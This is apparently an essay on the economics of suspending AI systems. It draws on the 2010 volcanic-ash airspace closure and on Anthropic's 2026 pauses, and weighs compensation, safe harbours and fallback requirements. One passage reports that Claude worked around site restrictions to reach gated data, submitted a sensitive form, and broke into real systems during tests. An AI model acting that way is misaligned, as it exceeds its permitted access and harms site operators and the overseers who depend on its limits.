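The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began sending ash towards Europe on 14 April 2010. Ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it, and in 1982 it stopped all four engines of a British Airways aircraft over Java. The guidance in 2010 was to avoid ash altogether, so authorities closed most of northern Europe's airspace within about a day. Officials had little chance to delay the closure over cost, because they were following a rule written before anyone knew who would lose money.

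The closure affected about 10 million passengers and around 100,000 flights. IATA, the airlines' trade association, estimated that airlines lost $1.7 billion in revenue. EU law also required airlines to pay for stranded passengers' meals and hotels, although the airlines had not caused the closure and could not end it. In *McDonagh v Ryanair* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that this duty had no limit in time or money, as long as the expenses were necessary and reasonable. The passenger in that case claimed almost €1,130 for a week's delay.

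Airlines therefore had a strong reason to get the airspace reopened. They sent up test flights, one with British Airways' chief executive on board, and reported no damage. On 20 April Britain's aviation regulator replaced the old guidance with a numerical limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air. The next month it allowed flights in up to 4 milligrams for limited periods, if the engine's maker agreed.

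Pressure over costs probably helped speed up the change, but regulators had also spent those days collecting measurements and persuading engine makers to agree, for the first time, on a safe concentration of ash. A few undamaged aircraft did not prove the airlines right. *Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles* (Gislason et al., 2011) found that ash from the early eruption was especially hard and sharp, and concluded that the concerns about aircraft had been well founded.

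If a similar rule required AI developers to cover their customers' losses during a government suspension, they would have the same reason to press officials to lift it early. That pressure could help if officials were being too cautious and the developer could supply useful tests, but it could be dangerous if officials gave in only because the developer kept pressing.

### When Anthropic stopped its own work

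AI developers have already suspended some uses of their systems when the losses fell mainly on themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, disclosed that Claude had acted improperly on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and had worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal effects. It still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the cut would last until the company could guarantee control of its agents.

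Customers could keep using Claude throughout. Anthropic's loss was slower and less realistic testing, because a model that normally works on the live web may behave differently without it. The public could eventually bear some of that loss if the tests miss a danger.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes larger stops that Anthropic had made earlier in the year. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. After discovering the break-ins, it briefly paused its internal cybersecurity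 evaluations and stopped higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks.

These stops show that a developer will sometimes interrupt its own work before anyone forces it to, but not how soon it would switch off a product. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing or pausing some work, "but neither is stopping".

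Under the formula, an internal stop might be easier because its total cost is much smaller. Suppose it cost $20 million, all borne by the developer, and the possible harm was the same $50 billion, of which the developer would bear 5 percent. The developer would act at a 0.8 percent probability of harm, compared with 12 percent for suspending the product. These figures are invented, and Anthropic has not published what its stops cost.

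Anthropic also had other reasons to act. The October cases involved government websites, and the company had briefed the White House. Some of the April work improved its models, since a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks is a worse product. A fair test of the theory would need a case in which stopping was expensive and the company could have kept the problem secret.

### What would improve the timing?

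Partial compensation can bring a decision-maker's share of the cost closer to its share of the harm. On the invented figures, a regulator that bore half the cost would suspend the system at the right point, while one that bore all of it would wait too long. Most agencies do not pay compensation from their own budgets, so a government would have to decide how much of it the agency should bear. It might do better to require officials to publish an estimate of the losses when they order a suspension, and to justify the order again every week or two.

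For customers, the conditions attached to a payment matter more than its size. If the 70 percent fund paid only firms with a tested fallback, the claims-handling firm would face an average loss of $90,000 a year without one. Buying the fallback would reduce the firm's annual cost to $56,000, made up of $50,000 for the fallback and $6,000 in average losses, so it would now buy it. The fund would also cost less, because its payment to the firm after a suspension would fall from $315,000 to $70,000.

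A second approach is to protect developers that stop in good faith. The Defense Production Act protects companies that obey orders under it, but a developer acting on its own suspicion needs different protection. One American model is Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which does not let a victim use a company's repairs or precautions after an injury as proof that it was negligent. Another is the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's "Fast Track" programme, for companies that report a possible defect and are ready to begin a recall within 20 working days. In return, the commission's staff do not make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous, because such a finding could hurt the company in court.

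Protection of this kind lowers the developer's cost of suspending, which should lead it to act earlier. The protection should not cover harm the system had already done, because the developer would then have less reason to find the flaw before launch. Lawmakers could also bar claims for lost profit after a good-faith stop but require the developer to refund its fees. The claims-handling firm would then recover $36,000 of its $450,000, a small share but more than standard contracts provide.

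Requiring firms to have a fallback would reduce the loss itself. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have and test a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function, and to identify alternatives. They must also consider the risk of depending too heavily on one supplier, but the Act does not make them keep a second one running. It would reach the claims-handling firm mainly through the insurers that hire it, which might demand a fallback in their contracts.

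Forrester recommended a similar approach to all businesses after the June 2026 suspension. It advised them to add software that can send work to different developers' models, ask suppliers for a list of the AI models in their products, and explore running some models on their own computers. It warned against simply replacing an American supplier with a European or Chinese one, since the new supplier would also be subject to its own government.

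A legal requirement to keep a fallback makes most sense where a suspension would hurt people other than the firm, such as policyholders or patients, because the firm has too little reason to protect them. A company that uses a model to draft internal newsletters would waste the $50,000 spent on a fallback. A fallback that relies on another model also fails if officials suspend every model with the same ability, so a hospital may need staff who can still do the work by hand.

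Narrower suspensions can help even when nobody has prepared. Kaplow (2003) compares compensation with other ways to soften a change in the law, including delaying it, introducing only part of it and exempting existing investments. Delay is little use in an emergency, but officials can often suspend part of a system. The Commerce Department exempted users it trusted when it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again before lifting the remaining controls.

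Suppose that blocking only cybersecurity requests would cost $100 million, compared with $1 billion for a complete suspension, and would prevent 80 percent of the $50 billion harm. The partial block would be worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeded 0.25 percent. A complete suspension would prevent another $10 billion of harm for an extra $900 million, so it would be better only if that probability exceeded 9 percent. But a developer can impose a partial block quickly only if it has already built the controls, and some of those controls would require customers to reveal more about who they are and what they use the model for.
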